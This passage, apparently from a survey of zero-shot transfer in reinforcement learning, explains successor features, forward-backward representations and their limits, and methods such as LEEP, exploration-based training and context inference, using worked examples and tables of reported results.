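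An agent can in principle shrink this term by storing more policies. Barreto and colleagues suggest spreading them across the space of weights and adding a new one only when its weights are far enough from all the others. But for the bound to guarantee a loss of at most 0.1 in the fruit example, some stored weights would have to lie within 0.005 of the new ones. Covering all pairs of prices between 0 and 1 that closely takes more than 12,000 policies, and the number grows exponentially with the number of features. In practice, a handful of policies often does quite well, so the bound is more useful for identifying sources of loss than for predicting its size.

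A reward lies outside the span of the features when no weighted sum of the features equals it. In 2018, Barreto and colleagues tested this case in a simulated room with televisions, balls, hats and balloons, using features that could only represent tasks in which hats and balloons gave the same reward. If a hat gives a reward of 1 and a balloon gives −1, the closest task these features can represent gives 0 for both, so the agent has no reason to seek hats or avoid balloons. Performance fell on some tasks of this kind but remained fairly good on most.

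Errors in the learned successor features can make the agent choose the wrong path. In the original fork with $w = (1, 0.8)$, an agent that has learned $(0, 1.05)$ for the right path, instead of the correct $(0, 0.9)$, values that path at 0.84. It therefore prefers right to left, which is valued at 0.81, and earns only 0.72. Overestimates do the most harm because the rule always selects the highest value. To limit the harm, the agent in the supplement to *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* keeps updating whichever stored successor features determined its latest choice.

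### What the first experiments found

The 2017 paper tested the method in a simulated four-room environment, where the agent picked up good objects and avoided bad ones on its way to a goal. Each of the 250 tasks lasted 20,000 steps and gave the objects different values. An agent with successor features earned more than twice the average return of one that used an earlier method for reusing old policies, which earned about twice as much as plain Q-learning. The agents kept learning during each task, so the experiment showed faster learning rather than zero-shot transfer.

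A second experiment came closer to zero-shot transfer. Barreto and colleagues trained a simulated two-joint arm to reach any one of four targets, and during training its return also rose on eight targets it had not trained on. But the features were the negated distances to all 12 targets, so the designers had supplied the test goals in advance. The experiment shows that the agent could recombine its policies for rewards that its features could already express, which is much easier than handling a goal the designers had not planned for.

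The simulated room with the four kinds of object was a harder test. The agent received only first-person images, and each task assigned a reward to each kind of object. After training on a few base tasks, the agent transferred to new ones by fitting $w$ and choosing among its stored policies. Barreto and colleagues compared this agent with others that used the same network but learned each new task by reinforcement learning, including one that fine-tuned the whole network.

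The transferring agent performed very well almost immediately. Some of the other agents eventually matched or overtook it, but learning in this environment takes hundreds of millions of steps. A combined agent, which used the transferred behaviour to train a new policy for the task, beat the rest on almost all of the test tasks. Successor features can therefore provide a good starting point for fine-tuning even where they fall short of the best policy. The transferring agent also coped with tasks that penalised some objects, although its training tasks had only given positive rewards.

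### Universal successor features

Each set of successor features is specific to one policy. *Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) found that transferring them sped up learning considerably, but identified this dependence on a single policy as a limitation. An agent with a hundred policies needs a hundred sets and has to search all of them whenever it acts.

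Borsa and colleagues replace the separate sets with a single network, $\psi(s, a, z)$, which takes a description $z$ of the policy as an extra input. They describe each policy by the weights for which it is optimal, so $z = (1, 0)$ stands for the apple policy. The value of that policy on a task with weights $w$ is then

$$Q(s, a, w, z) = \psi(s, a, z) \cdot w$$

The network can estimate successor features for policies the agent has never followed. For a new task $w'$, the agent can set $z = w'$ and act directly on the resulting estimates. Di Ventura and colleagues call this instant extraction and treat it as zero-shot transfer in the strictest sense, because the computation doesn't grow with the number of policies the network represents. They regard a search over stored policies as a borderline case.

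Universal successor features let an agent reduce the distance to the new task at the risk of more learning error. If the agent considers only the policies it trained on, its estimates are likely to be good, but it may have no policy that suits the new task. If it queries the network at $z = w'$, the distance is zero, but the network may be wrong about a policy it was not trained on. In the fruit example, a correct answer at $z = (1, 1)$ would be $(0.729, 0.6561)$ for the middle path, and the agent would take that path. A network that simply averaged its answers for the two stored policies would return about $(0.36, 0.36)$, which is again worth 0.729, and the agent would still go right.

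The designer can improve the network's outputs by training it on many values of $z$. This requires no extra tasks, because the agent can update the successor features of any policy from the steps it has already recorded. In the traveller example, Borsa and colleagues still trained on only the coffee and food tasks, but sampled $z$ from the whole range of preferences. The agent quickly came close to the best possible return.

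In the simulated room, the agents trained on four tasks, each rewarding one kind of object, with $z$ at first sampled only near those tasks. Agents that consulted the four training policies then did better than agents that queried the network at $w'$ alone. Adding the policy for $w'$ to those four sometimes lowered performance, especially when the new task had negative rewards, probably because the estimates at $w'$ were poor. When $z$ was sampled more widely, querying at $w'$ alone did almost as well as consulting the training policies, though this comparison rests on only three runs.

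Borsa and colleagues also give a version of the error bound, but without the factor $2/(1-\gamma)$ on the learning error that appears in the 2017 paper's proof. Di Ventura and colleagues build on the version without it. With a discount factor of 0.9, the omission makes learning errors look 20 times less harmful, which matters for a method that deliberately accepts more of them. However, *Predictive representations* (2024), a review of the field, points out that a shared network may also learn better, because what it learns about one policy can help with the others.

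### When the dynamics change too

Successor features summarise the consequences of a policy under particular dynamics, so they become inaccurate when the dynamics change. Suppose mud on the left path doubles the walk to the apple from three steps to six. The apple is now worth 0.59, but the stored successor features still give 0.81. With $w = (1, 0.8)$, the agent keeps going left, even though going right is now better, at 0.72.

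*Robust Successor Features* (Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to new dynamics. It represents the transition probabilities as a weighted sum of known features, as the original method does with the reward. With dynamics weights $p$ and reward weights $w$, the value is $p^\top \tau\, w$, where $\tau$ is a stored matrix that the agent learned under earlier dynamics. If the new dynamics differ from the earlier ones, this formula applies the new dynamics only to the first step. The error bound therefore gains terms that grow with the difference between the old and new dynamics and vanish when they are the same.

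The method reached a policy accuracy of 93.6% on unseen combinations of reward and dynamics in a small grid world, compared with 86.7% for universal successor features. A version of the same network trained with varied dynamics but a fixed reward reached 91.3%, so most of the gain may come from varying the dynamics during training. The method also requires the agent to describe the new dynamics using features it already has, which is a demanding requirement for a robot in an unfamiliar environment.

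### Where the features come from

In the fruit example, the designer knew in advance that apples and pears would matter. When nobody knows which features matter, the agent has to learn them. Barreto and colleagues found that learning the features $\phi$ together with the successor features $\psi$ was unstable, because every change to $\phi$ also changes the correct $\psi$. They instead used the rewards of the base tasks as features. If one base task gives rewards of $(1, 0)$ for apples and pears and another gives $(1, 1)$, the reward for the task $(1, 0.8)$ is 0.2 times the first plus 0.8 times the second. The successor features are then the ordinary Q-values of each policy on each base task.

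A set of base tasks can cover every reward and still yield useless policies. Suppose each base task penalises one kind of object and gives no positive reward. The rewards span the same space as before, since a weight can be negative, but standing still is optimal in every task. An agent that has stored only these policies has little useful behaviour to reuse when a new task rewards it for televisions. The 2018 paper left open how to choose base tasks whose policies, as well as their rewards, cover what the agent may later need.

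Di Ventura and colleagues call the general problem the curse of $\phi$. The agent must choose its features before it knows the reward, but those features determine which rewards it can express. Features chosen by a separate objective may also have successor features that are hard to learn. Forward-backward representations avoid this separate choice by learning to predict future states directly.

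## Learning one representation for every reward

Ahmed Touati and Yann Ollivier proposed forward-backward (FB) representations in 2021. The method uses Dayan's idea of counting visits to states, and compresses the counts so that a neural network can learn them. It is now one of the best-known ways to build a behavioural foundation model, an agent that pretrains without task rewards and returns a policy for whatever reward function it later receives.

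### The successor measure

The successor measure extends visit counts to continuous states by counting visits to a set of states $X$, such as all positions in which a robot's gripper is within a centimetre of a cup:

$$M^\pi(s, a, X) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(S_{t+1} \in X \mid s, a, \pi)$$

FB methods compare these visits with a fixed dataset in which states occur with distribution $\rho$. The density $m^\pi(s, a, s^+)$ is the policy's discounted visits near $s^+$ divided by the share of the data near $s^+$. The value of an action is then an average over the data:

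$$Q^\pi_r(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s^+ \sim \rho}\left[m^\pi(s, a, s^+)\, r(s^+)\right]$$

If the data contain all 16 squares of the four-by-four grid equally often, each density is 16 times the visit count. For the agent that goes north first, the top-left corner has a visit count of 0.81, so its density is 12.96. With the goal in that corner, the average is 12.96/16 = 0.81, the same return as before.

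### Splitting the measure in two

FB approximates the density by multiplying two vectors of $d$ numbers each:

$$m^{\pi_z}(s, a, s^+) \approx F(s, a, z)^\top B(s^+)$$

The forward vector $F$ describes where the agent is heading, and the backward vector $B$ describes a state where it might arrive. The third input, $z$, is also a vector of $d$ numbers and specifies which policy the agent follows. Since $F$ doesn't depend on $s^+$, it comes out of the average:

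$$Q^{\pi_z}_r(s,a) \approx F(s,a,z)^\top\, \mathbb{E}_{s^+ \sim \rho}\left[B(s^+)\, r(s^+)\right] = F(s,a,z)^\top z_r$$

The whole reward function is now a vector $z_r$, the average of $B$ over the data weighted by the reward. This vector has the same length as $z$, so FB can label each policy by the reward it suits, as universal successor features do:

$$\pi_z(s) = \arg\max_a F(s,a,z)^\top z$$

Given a new reward, the agent computes $z_r$ and follows $\pi_{z_r}$. If $F$ and $B$ are exact, this policy is optimal because it always takes the action with the highest value under its own Q-function. In theory, one pretrained model therefore yields an optimal policy for any bounded reward, and each new reward requires computing only an average.

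The grid is small enough to write out an exact version. Let $B$ have 16 entries, with a 1 for the square it describes and 0 elsewhere. Then $z_r$ is the list of rewards, each divided by 16, and $F$ is a list of visit densities. For a goal in the bottom-right corner, $z_r$ has 1/16 in that entry. If we ignore what happens after the goal, $F$ for a first move east has entries of 16, 14.4 and 12.96 along the bottom row, and the value is 12.96/16, or 0.81. A first move north has a value of 0.66, because it leaves the goal four more steps away. The agent therefore goes east, although it has not stored a policy from any earlier task with that goal.

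To learn $F$ and $B$, the algorithm takes recorded steps from $s$ to $s'$, draws a random $z$ and a random state $s^+$ from the data, and minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(F(s,a,z)^\top B(s^+) - \gamma\, \bar F(s', \pi_z(s'), z)^\top \bar B(s^+)\big)^2\Big] - 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[F(s,a,z)^\top B(s')\big]$$

The bars mark slowly updated copies of the networks. The squared term makes the visits predicted from one state agree with the discounted prediction from the next, and the last term raises the prediction for the state the agent entered. None of these terms includes a task reward. Another term keeps the entries of $B$ uncorrelated and fixes their scale, because otherwise $F$ could double while $B$ halved.

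### Direct methods and TD-JEPA

Di Ventura and colleagues distinguish methods like FB, which assemble a value from parts, from direct methods, which learn $Q(s, a, z)$ as a single function that takes a description $z$ of the task as an input. The oldest direct approach learns goal-conditioned values, where $z$ is the state to reach. This suits navigation, but it can't represent a task such as running at a steady speed.

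Hilbert representations (HILP) extend it by learning a map $\phi$ in which the distance between two states matches the number of steps between them. The agent then trains a policy for each direction $z$ with the reward

$$r_z(s, s') = \big(\phi(s') - \phi(s)\big)^\top z$$

In a straight corridor, $\phi$ could be the agent's position, so $z = 1$ rewards steps to the right and $z = -1$ rewards steps to the left. For a new task, the agent uses least squares to find the $z$ whose reward best fits the task's reward. A reward for standing still in the middle fits neither direction.

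Functional reward encoding (FRE) drops the link to distance. A transformer compresses a sample of states and their rewards into a code $z$, and the agent learns values for many such codes. Its training rewards are a mixture of goals, linear functions and randomly generated neural networks, so somebody has to guess in advance what kinds of reward will matter. Different rewards can also get the same code, so the agent has to treat them alike. Di Ventura and colleagues expect the resulting error to grow as the code gets shorter.

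TD-JEPA keeps the structure of successor features but addresses the curse of $\phi$. It learns the features together with a predictor $T$ of their future totals, by minimising

$$\big\| T(\phi(s), a, w) - \bar\phi(s') - \gamma\, \bar T(\bar\phi(s'), a', w) \big\|^2$$

This is the successor-feature recursion with $\phi$ on both sides, so errors in predicting the future also shape the features. Features that were the same in every state would be perfectly predictable but useless, so TD-JEPA includes a penalty that keeps them distinct.

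### Objections to the general claim

*Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* introduced FB. In *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) examine when this is possible and find problems with both the size of the representation and the way it is learned.

An exact representation needs at least as many dimensions as there are state-action pairs, because the table of visits for any single policy has full rank. No row is a combination of the others, so a product of thinner matrices can't reproduce the table. The four-by-four grid has 64 state-action pairs and would need 64 dimensions. The 16 used above are enough only because the reward there depends on the square and not on the action. With continuous states, the requirement is infinite, and a larger network doesn't help if its output vectors have a fixed length. Zheng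 and colleagues used 50 or 128 dimensions in their experiments.

With too few dimensions, the agent can't distinguish some rewards from no reward. Suppose $B$ gives two squares the same vector and they are equally common in the data. A reward of 1 for entering one square and −1 for entering the other then averages to $z_r = 0$, and every action in every state has a predicted value of 0. The agent learns nothing about the task from its reward, so it has no reason to prefer the good square. This problem matters more than the size of the error in the Q-values, which Zheng and colleagues prove can be arbitrarily large for such a reward. Their proof multiplies the reward by larger and larger numbers, which doesn't change which policy is best. Many rewards that people care about, such as running speed, vary smoothly from state to state, which is probably why 50 dimensions often work tolerably well.

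The other problem is that training is circular. When an agent evaluates a fixed policy, each ideal update shrinks the distance between any two estimates to at most $\gamma$ times what it was, so repeated updates must converge to one answer. In FB, however, $F$ determines the policy, and the policy determines the visits that $F$ has to predict, so each update to $F$ also changes its target.

Zheng and colleagues prove that the usual convergence argument fails for FB. Rotating all the vectors in $F$ and $B$ in the same way leaves every product $F^\top B$ unchanged, so the original and rotated pairs give the same estimate of the successor measure. But the policy multiplies $F$ by $z$, which has not rotated, so the two pairs can lead to different actions. The next update can then turn identical estimates into different ones, which means it doesn't always bring estimates closer together, as the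 usual argument requires. Zheng and colleagues leave open whether FB converges for some other reason.

They also trained FB in an environment with only three states and three actions, using a nine-dimensional representation so that its size was not the obstacle. After 100,000 gradient steps, the squared error in the successor measure had levelled off at about 0.04. Other learning rates, another network design and a second small environment did not fix the problem.

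### Learning from one fixed policy

Their remedy, one-step FB, learns the successor measure of a single policy, the one that collected the data. $F$ no longer takes $z$ as input, and the next action in the training loss comes from the dataset instead of from $\pi_z$, so the target stays fixed. In the three-state environment, the errors fell to $10^{-7}$ or less within 40,000 steps. The paper's claim of errors 100,000 times smaller than FB's is based on this experiment, but each method's error is relative to its own target, and one-step FB's target is much easier to learn.

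For a new reward, the agent computes $z_r$ as before. The product $F(s,a)^\top z_r$ is now the value of taking action $a$ and then following the data-collecting policy. The agent takes the action with the highest value, which is one step of policy improvement. With continuous actions, a policy network learns to choose these actions for many values of $z$ during pretraining.

One step is enough in the open grid if the data come from random moves. A random walker tends to reach the goal sooner from squares closer to it, so following the values leads the agent towards the goal. But if the shortest route runs along the edge of a cliff, a random walker would often fall off, which gives the route a low value. The agent then takes a long detour, even though it would never step over the edge itself. One-step FB is therefore not guaranteed to find the optimal policy, even with a perfect representation.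 Di Ventura and colleagues point out that this remains true even if the data cover every state and action, because the values are still calculated as if the agent returned to the old behaviour after its first action.

Zheng and colleagues compared the methods on 46 tasks in ten simulated domains. They computed $z_r$ from 100,000 recorded steps labelled with the new reward. The first four rows below are returns, with a maximum of 250 for the Jaco arm and 1,000 for the others. The remaining rows are success rates in per cent. ICVF is another method that first learns features of states and then trains policies on them.

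| Domain | FB | One-step FB | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 400 | 379 | 619 (ICVF) |
| Cheetah | 271 | 378 | 187 (ICVF) |
| Quadruped | 246 | 645 | 546 (ICVF) |
| Jaco arm | 10 | 22 | 23 (ICVF) |
| Ant in a large maze | 25 | 30 | 34 (HILP) |
| Ant in a maze with teleports | 16 | 11 | 29 (ICVF) |
| Moving one cube | 2 | 3 | 30 (HILP) |
| Drawer, window and cube | 6 | 8 | 19 (HILP) |
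| Moving one cube, from images | 12 | 14 | 13 (TD-JEPA) |
| Drawer, window and cube, from images | 13 | 16 | 11 (TD-JEPA) |

One-step FB beat FB in eight of the ten domains. Zheng and colleagues report an average zero-shot improvement of 24% in the abstract, without naming the baseline, but in the results they report an average score 1.4 times that of FB. The 1.4 figure matches the average of the ten domain ratios, which large gains on the quadruped and the Jaco arm raise considerably. The median gain over FB is about 28%.

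So giving up the guarantee did little harm in these domains and usually improved performance. But no method succeeded in more than 34% of episodes in any of the six goal-reaching domains. Zheng and colleagues suspect that sparse rewards are hard for one-step FB because $z_r$ then depends on the backward vector of a single goal, whereas HILP learns distances to goals explicitly. They tuned several settings separately for each domain, and performance was sensitive to some of them. Tuning them in a new environment requires at least a few tasks with known rewards.

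### Trading one error for another

In a smaller experiment, Di Ventura and colleagues compared FB with both the stored-policy and universal versions of successor features in a Four Rooms grid with 104 states and 4 actions. They could calculate every optimal policy and successor measure exactly, so any error came from the representation.

Each feature in the two successor-feature methods marked a block of squares. With few, large blocks, both methods had the same reward error, because they could not express a reward for one square within a block. The error vanished once every square had its own feature. FB had no reward error at any size. Its main error came from representing the successor measure in too few dimensions, and adding dimensions reduced it.

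As dimensions were added, however, the agent with stored policies had to cover a growing space of tasks with a fixed number of policies, so its best match for a new task got worse. Universal successor features and FB avoided this problem, but their error from covering all tasks with a single model grew. The total error remained similar for all three methods.

This is good evidence that FB does not automatically escape the limits of successor features. It doesn't bear on the circular training problem, though, because Di Ventura and colleagues calculated $B$ directly from the successor measures of the training tasks instead of learning it together with $F$. Their comparison did not include HILP, FRE or TD-JEPA.

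### Tasks that one representation can cover

FB is meant for tasks that share states, actions and dynamics and differ only in reward, such as a moved goal, a different running speed or a new penalty for entering a corridor. The reward must depend only on the current state and action, so a task that requires pressing two buttons in the right order qualifies only if the state records which buttons the agent has already pressed. Someone must also be able to score states numerically, since $z_r$ is an average computed from those scores.

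The data must cover the behaviour that the new reward requires. When an agent learns from a fixed dataset, $\pi_z$ may choose actions that the dataset doesn't contain. If $F$ overestimates the value of such an action, no new experience corrects the mistake, and training spreads it to other states. *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Zheng, Teyssier and colleagues, 2025) found many negative values in the successor measures that FB had learned, which must be errors because a successor measure counts visits.

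BREEZE estimates values only from actions in the dataset. Its policy is a diffusion model that generates several plausible actions for the agent to choose from. BREEZE also uses more elaborate networks for $F$ and $B$. The tests used data from several exploration methods, first the full datasets and then random samples of 100,000 steps. On data from a method that seeks out novel states, FB's score for the walker fell from 661 to 264 with the smaller sample, while BREEZE's fell from 693 to 525. For the quadruped, FB fell from 671 to 176 and BREEZE from 725 to 474. On quadruped data from another exploration method, however, BREEZE fell from 389 to 181, slightly below FB's 198.

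The source of the data matters even when there is plenty of it. With full datasets, FB scored from 338 to 661 on the walker, depending on which exploration method collected the data. In tests on ant mazes, Zheng and colleagues found that data full of highly suboptimal trajectories lowered the scores of both FB and one-step FB, while thinner coverage of low-reward regions made little difference.

The two papers also report different scores for ordinary FB on the quadruped, 671 in the BREEZE paper and 246 in the one-step paper, although both used data from the same exploration method. Their implementations differ, and Zheng, Teyssier and colleagues report the best result reached during training, while the other group averages three late checkpoints. The gap is larger than the improvement either group found for its own method on that robot, so we can't tell which method is best by comparing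 scores from different papers.

A change of dynamics breaks the method for a different reason. Suppose an agent pretrains on mazes whose doors are in different places, and it can't see which maze it is in. From the same square, the way out is to the left in one maze and to the right in another. FB learns an average of the two successor measures, and the resulting policy may suit neither maze. Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics*, tested this on 30 training layouts and 20 new ones. In four-room mazes, FB failed even on the layouts it had trained on, scoring 0.25 on those and 0.15 on the new ones, no better than random actions.

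In their method, Belief-FB, a transformer takes a stretch of exploration in the current environment and summarises the dynamics as a vector, which becomes an extra input to $F$. A refinement, Rotation-FB, also draws $z$ from a different region for each environment, so that policies for conflicting mazes interfere less. On new four-room layouts, Belief-FB scored 0.40 and Rotation-FB 0.61. When a simulated ant had to walk as fast as possible in wind from an unfamiliar direction, FB scored 250 and Rotation-FB 640.

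Telling the agent which environment it is in does not help it generalise to new ones. When Bobrin and colleagues gave FB a label for each environment, it scored 0.90 on the training mazes but 0.10 on the new ones. A label for an unfamiliar maze carries no information about where its doors are. With the ant, FB's score fell from 780 in familiar winds to 50 in new ones.

Belief-FB and Rotation-FB get that information from a trajectory of random exploration in the new environment. Bobrin and colleagues call the result zero-shot because the trajectory contains no rewards and the networks don't train on it. It would not qualify under Kirk and colleagues' stricter definition, which rules out collecting data from the test environment beforehand. The exploration had to last about 100 steps, the length of a full episode, because shorter stretches gave poor results. Performance rose quickly as the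 number of pretraining environments increased to about 25, after which adding more improved it by less than 3%.

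## Training one policy on many tasks

A simpler way to prepare an agent for new tasks is to train one policy on many tasks and run it unchanged on others. In the four-by-four grid with twelve training goals, the designer hopes the network learns to walk towards whatever goal it sees, instead of memorising twelve routes. The agent doesn't need a reward function for the new task, and the dynamics and images may change along with the goal.

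Robotics researchers now use this approach with large models. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) starts with a policy that succeeds some of the time on many tasks. In each round, the robot attempts every training task several times with the policy frozen, and the researchers then update the policy on all the new experience. The test tasks may differ from the training tasks but must be related to them.

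### Why the best training policy can fail

A policy that is optimal on every training task can be a poor choice for new ones, even when the tasks are closely related. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, give the example of a robot zookeeper that must find the otters in a zoo it hasn't visited. It can peek through the enclosure windows, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map, which always shows the right enclosure. With enough practice the robot reads every training map perfectly, so training favours the map. But it may misread the map of a new zoo, and if it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, peeking would work better.

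Ghosh and colleagues tested the same idea with a guessing game. The agent sees a picture of an item of clothing and has to name which of ten kinds it is. A wrong guess earns a reward of −1 and the agent guesses again at the same picture, up to 20 times. A correct guess ends the episode. The researchers trained a deep Q-network (DQN), which is Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table, on 10,000 pictures. On a new picture, it either guessed correctly at once or repeated its wrong guess until it reached the limit, because its only input, the picture, did not change. An agent that guessed at random after its first mistake did better on new pictures, as did one that worked through the labels by elimination, although all three performed equally well in training.

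Suppose that, judging from the training pictures, a new picture is a shirt with probability 0.6, a coat with 0.3 and a dress with 0.1. An agent that always answers "shirt" makes $0.4 \times 20 = 8$ wrong guesses on average. One that tries shirt, coat and dress in turn makes $0.3 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 2 = 0.5$. An agent with no memory can't rule out labels it has already tried. It does best by guessing at random, with probabilities proportional to the square roots of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and makes about 1.7 wrong guesses on average. An agent that has learned every training label can't learn any of this from training, because it never needs a second guess there.

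### The epistemic POMDP

In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the agent doesn't see the whole state. Ghosh and colleagues treat the guessing game as a POMDP in which the correct labelling rule is a hidden part of the state. Although each picture determines its label, many rules fit the training examples, and the agent doesn't know which is correct.

Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the agent's training experience and $P(\mathcal{M} \mid \mathcal{D})$ the probability, given that experience, that $\mathcal{M}$ is the true environment. In the epistemic POMDP ("epistemic" because the uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge), each episode draws an environment from this distribution and keeps it until the episode ends. The agent sees its state but not which environment it is in. The expected return of a policy is

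$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{M} \sim P(\mathcal{M} \mid \mathcal{D})}\left[J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi)\right]$$

If the agent's prior beliefs are correct, this equals its expected return at test time. Each $\mathcal{M}$ is a whole contextual MDP with its own rules for the unseen contexts, so the agent is uncertain about how the task family works even if it can see the current context.

The best policy in such a problem usually needs memory, because early events in an episode are evidence about the hidden environment. This also applies to the rooms with two doors if the agent may try both.

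Ghosh and colleagues also prove that a policy can be optimal in nearly all the environments the agent considers possible and still do worse than random actions. Suppose an action called "switch" earns 1 per step in 99% of these environments and loses 199 per step in the other 1%, while "stay" always earns 0. Always switching is optimal in 99% of the environments, but its average reward is $0.99 - 1.99 = -1$ per step. Choosing between the two actions at random averages $-0.5$. The proof relies on a rare and very large penalty, which might exist for a robot working near people but may not exist in a video game.

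The best action may even be one that isn't optimal in any of the possible environments. Suppose there are two equally likely environments and two switches. The first switch earns 1 in the first environment and loses 2 in the second, and the second switch does the reverse. An agent without memory should leave both alone, because either switch loses 0.5 on average, even though one of them is the right choice in each environment. An agent that remembered its rewards could try a switch once and then earn 1 on every later step. Peeking through the windows is a similar compromise, since it isn't optimal in any of the training zoos.

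The amount of randomness in a policy has to depend on how uncertain the agent is. An agent in a maze should act decisively where the layout is familiar and try different routes where it isn't, so making the policy more random everywhere doesn't solve the problem in general.

Their algorithm, LEEP, estimates this uncertainty with four policies. Each trains on its own random resample of the training levels, using PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and pays a penalty for disagreeing with the combined policy:

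$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\max_i \pi_i(a \mid s)}{\sum_{a'} \max_i \pi_i(a' \mid s)}$$

If every policy gives "left" a probability of 0.9, so does the combination. If one policy gives "left" a probability of 0.9 and another gives "right" 0.9, the combination chooses each direction half the time.

In 2021, Ghosh and colleagues tested LEEP on four Procgen games with 200 training levels each. It beat ordinary PPO on unseen levels in three games and matched it in the fourth. An ensemble without the penalty also improved on PPO in the maze game, but by less than LEEP did. The researchers had picked games in which earlier work had found a large gap between training and test returns, so the gains are probably larger than in a typical game.

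### More tasks and more varied ones

The most direct remedy is to train on more tasks, which leaves fewer environments consistent with the agent's experience. When Ghosh and colleagues trained PPO on only 50 levels of the maze game, its return on unseen levels fell during training and ended below that of the untrained, random policy. LEEP avoided this decline. The 2020 Procgen paper reported that agents in some games needed as many as 10,000 levels to generalise well.

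Ye and colleagues (2023), cited in *World Action Planner* (2026), proved bounds on a policy's average shortfall on new tasks. The bounds are similar to those for supervised learning, which typically shrink with the square root of the number of examples, so halving the bound takes about four times as many training tasks.

The choice of tasks matters as well as their number. If two features always change together, such as wall colour and floor pattern, an agent can't tell which one matters. Designers of robot simulators therefore vary friction, masses and textures independently at random, a method called domain randomisation.

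When training environments are hard to add, a designer may still be able to score a policy on others. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers an agent that trains in a few environments and has access to many more for validation, but can't observe its trajectories there. Ordinary policy-gradient training needs those trajectories, so the method adjusts the training reward instead. This is a useful compromise, but the validation environments no longer count as unseen, so a fair test needs a third set.

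### Exploring more of each training task

An agent can also get more variety from the tasks it already has. Once it finds a good route, ordinary training keeps it near that route, so it learns little about the rest of the environment.

Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2023), in *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, studied this in a small grid of four rooms. The agent trained from 40 starting states, which varied the agent's position and direction, the goal and the placement of the doorways. The probability that it took a random action fell steadily to a low level over the first 50,000 to 500,000 steps, depending on the run. Its replay buffer (the store of past steps that a DQN trains on) could hold all 500,000 steps, so later steps did not overwrite the early exploration.

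Longer exploration barely changed the return on the training tasks, but it made the policy optimal in more of the reachable states. It also raised returns on 40 new starting states that the agent could have reached in training, and on 40 unreachable ones with unfamiliar doorways. Each result averages 100 runs, so the trend is reliable, at least in this very small environment.

*Explore-Go*, whose agent learned to ignore the background colour in the cross-shaped grid, applies the idea to algorithms such as PPO, which can't train on old data. A separate policy explores at the start of each training episode, and the main agent learns only from what follows, so in effect it starts each episode somewhere new. There is no exploration phase at test time.

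The method was much less effective in Procgen. Weltevrede and colleagues allowed up to 200 exploration steps per episode and trained the exploration policy to seek out novel states. On unseen levels, Explore-Go appeared to do better than PPO in three of the 16 games and worse in two, with no clear difference in the other 11. With five runs per game, even the three gains are uncertain. All three were in games where other objects move on their own, so waiting is enough to produce a new situation. Weltevrede and colleagues suspect that their exploration policy was too weak to reach interesting states in the other games. The exploration steps also use up part of the training budget without teaching the main agent anything. A later version, *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, combines Explore-Go with several other algorithms and tests it on first-person navigation and simulated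 robot control.

### Giving or inferring the context

A policy that can't detect the context has to compromise between tasks. In the earlier example of the fork, an apple on the left path is worth 0.81, or 0.59 if the path is muddy, and a pear on the right path is worth 0.72. If half the tasks are muddy and the agent can't see the mud, going left earns 0.70 on average, so the best fixed policy always goes right and earns 0.72. An agent that could see the mud would average 0.765. *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly criticises domain randomisation for often producing policies that transfer well but are suboptimal in individual environments.

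The simplest solution is to add the context to the policy's input. *World Action Planner* assumes that the context is available, and notes that modern robot policies already receive it as a written instruction. The agent has to infer hidden properties, such as friction, from the results of its actions.

Usually, a network called an encoder first learns to summarise recent steps to help predict the next state. The designer then freezes the encoder and trains a policy on its output. Ndir, Biedenkapp and Awad (2024), in *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, train the encoder and the policy together, so that the encoder keeps only the information that helps the policy act. At test time, the encoder receives only the steps of the current episode and starts with no information.

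The experiments used four simulated control problems, each with one property that varied. The table gives the area under the reward curve during training, averaged over ten runs. Higher values are better.

| Problem (what varies) | Context hidden | Context given | Encoder trained to predict | Encoder trained with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole (time between steps) | 287,170 | 283,847 | 285,018 | 285,528 |
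| Swinging up a pendulum (length) | −115,649 | −80,745 | −108,771 | −78,892 |
| Driving up a hill (engine power) | 1,722 | 1,104,599 | 103,512 | 510,677 |
| Four-legged walking (body mass) | 57,552 | −20,673 | 53,651 | 62,282 |

These figures measure how fast the agents learned their training tasks, although Ndir and colleagues also report that joint training beat earlier context-learning methods in unseen settings. They intended the agent with the true context as an upper bound, but it came last in two of the four problems, so giving an agent the true context doesn't ensure that the network learns to use it. The encoder's task is also easier in training, when it can use any recorded steps from the same context, than at the start of a test episode.

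In the pole-balancing task, all four agents scored within about 1% of each other. A single fixed behaviour probably works at every time interval. If so, an agent can perform well without inferring the context. *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?* (2026) is about this problem. A simple check is to compare the agent with a well-trained policy that has no access to the context.

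*Dynamic Context Scheduling* (2026) instead changes the context during training episodes, which is easy in a simulator. This departs from the definition of a contextual MDP, which fixes the context within each episode, but a policy that has learned to handle friction that changes halfway through an episode may be more robust to an unfamiliar constant value.

### Learning from very few contexts

If the designer knows the equations of motion, they can generate some of the missing variety by calculation. The method of Chapman and colleagues, who train in a single context and assume smooth dynamics, alters each recorded step to show roughly what would have happened in a nearby context. If a step in context $c_0$ led to state $s'$, the altered step leads to

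$$s' + \frac{\partial T}{\partial c}\,(c - c_0)$$

where $T$ is the function that gives the next state, and the method adjusts the reward in a similar way. Suppose a push moved a cart to 2 metres when friction was 0.5, and the equations say that the final position falls by 0.4 metres per unit of friction. For friction of 0.6, the altered step ends at 1.96 metres. The agent can train on many such steps without ever entering the other contexts.

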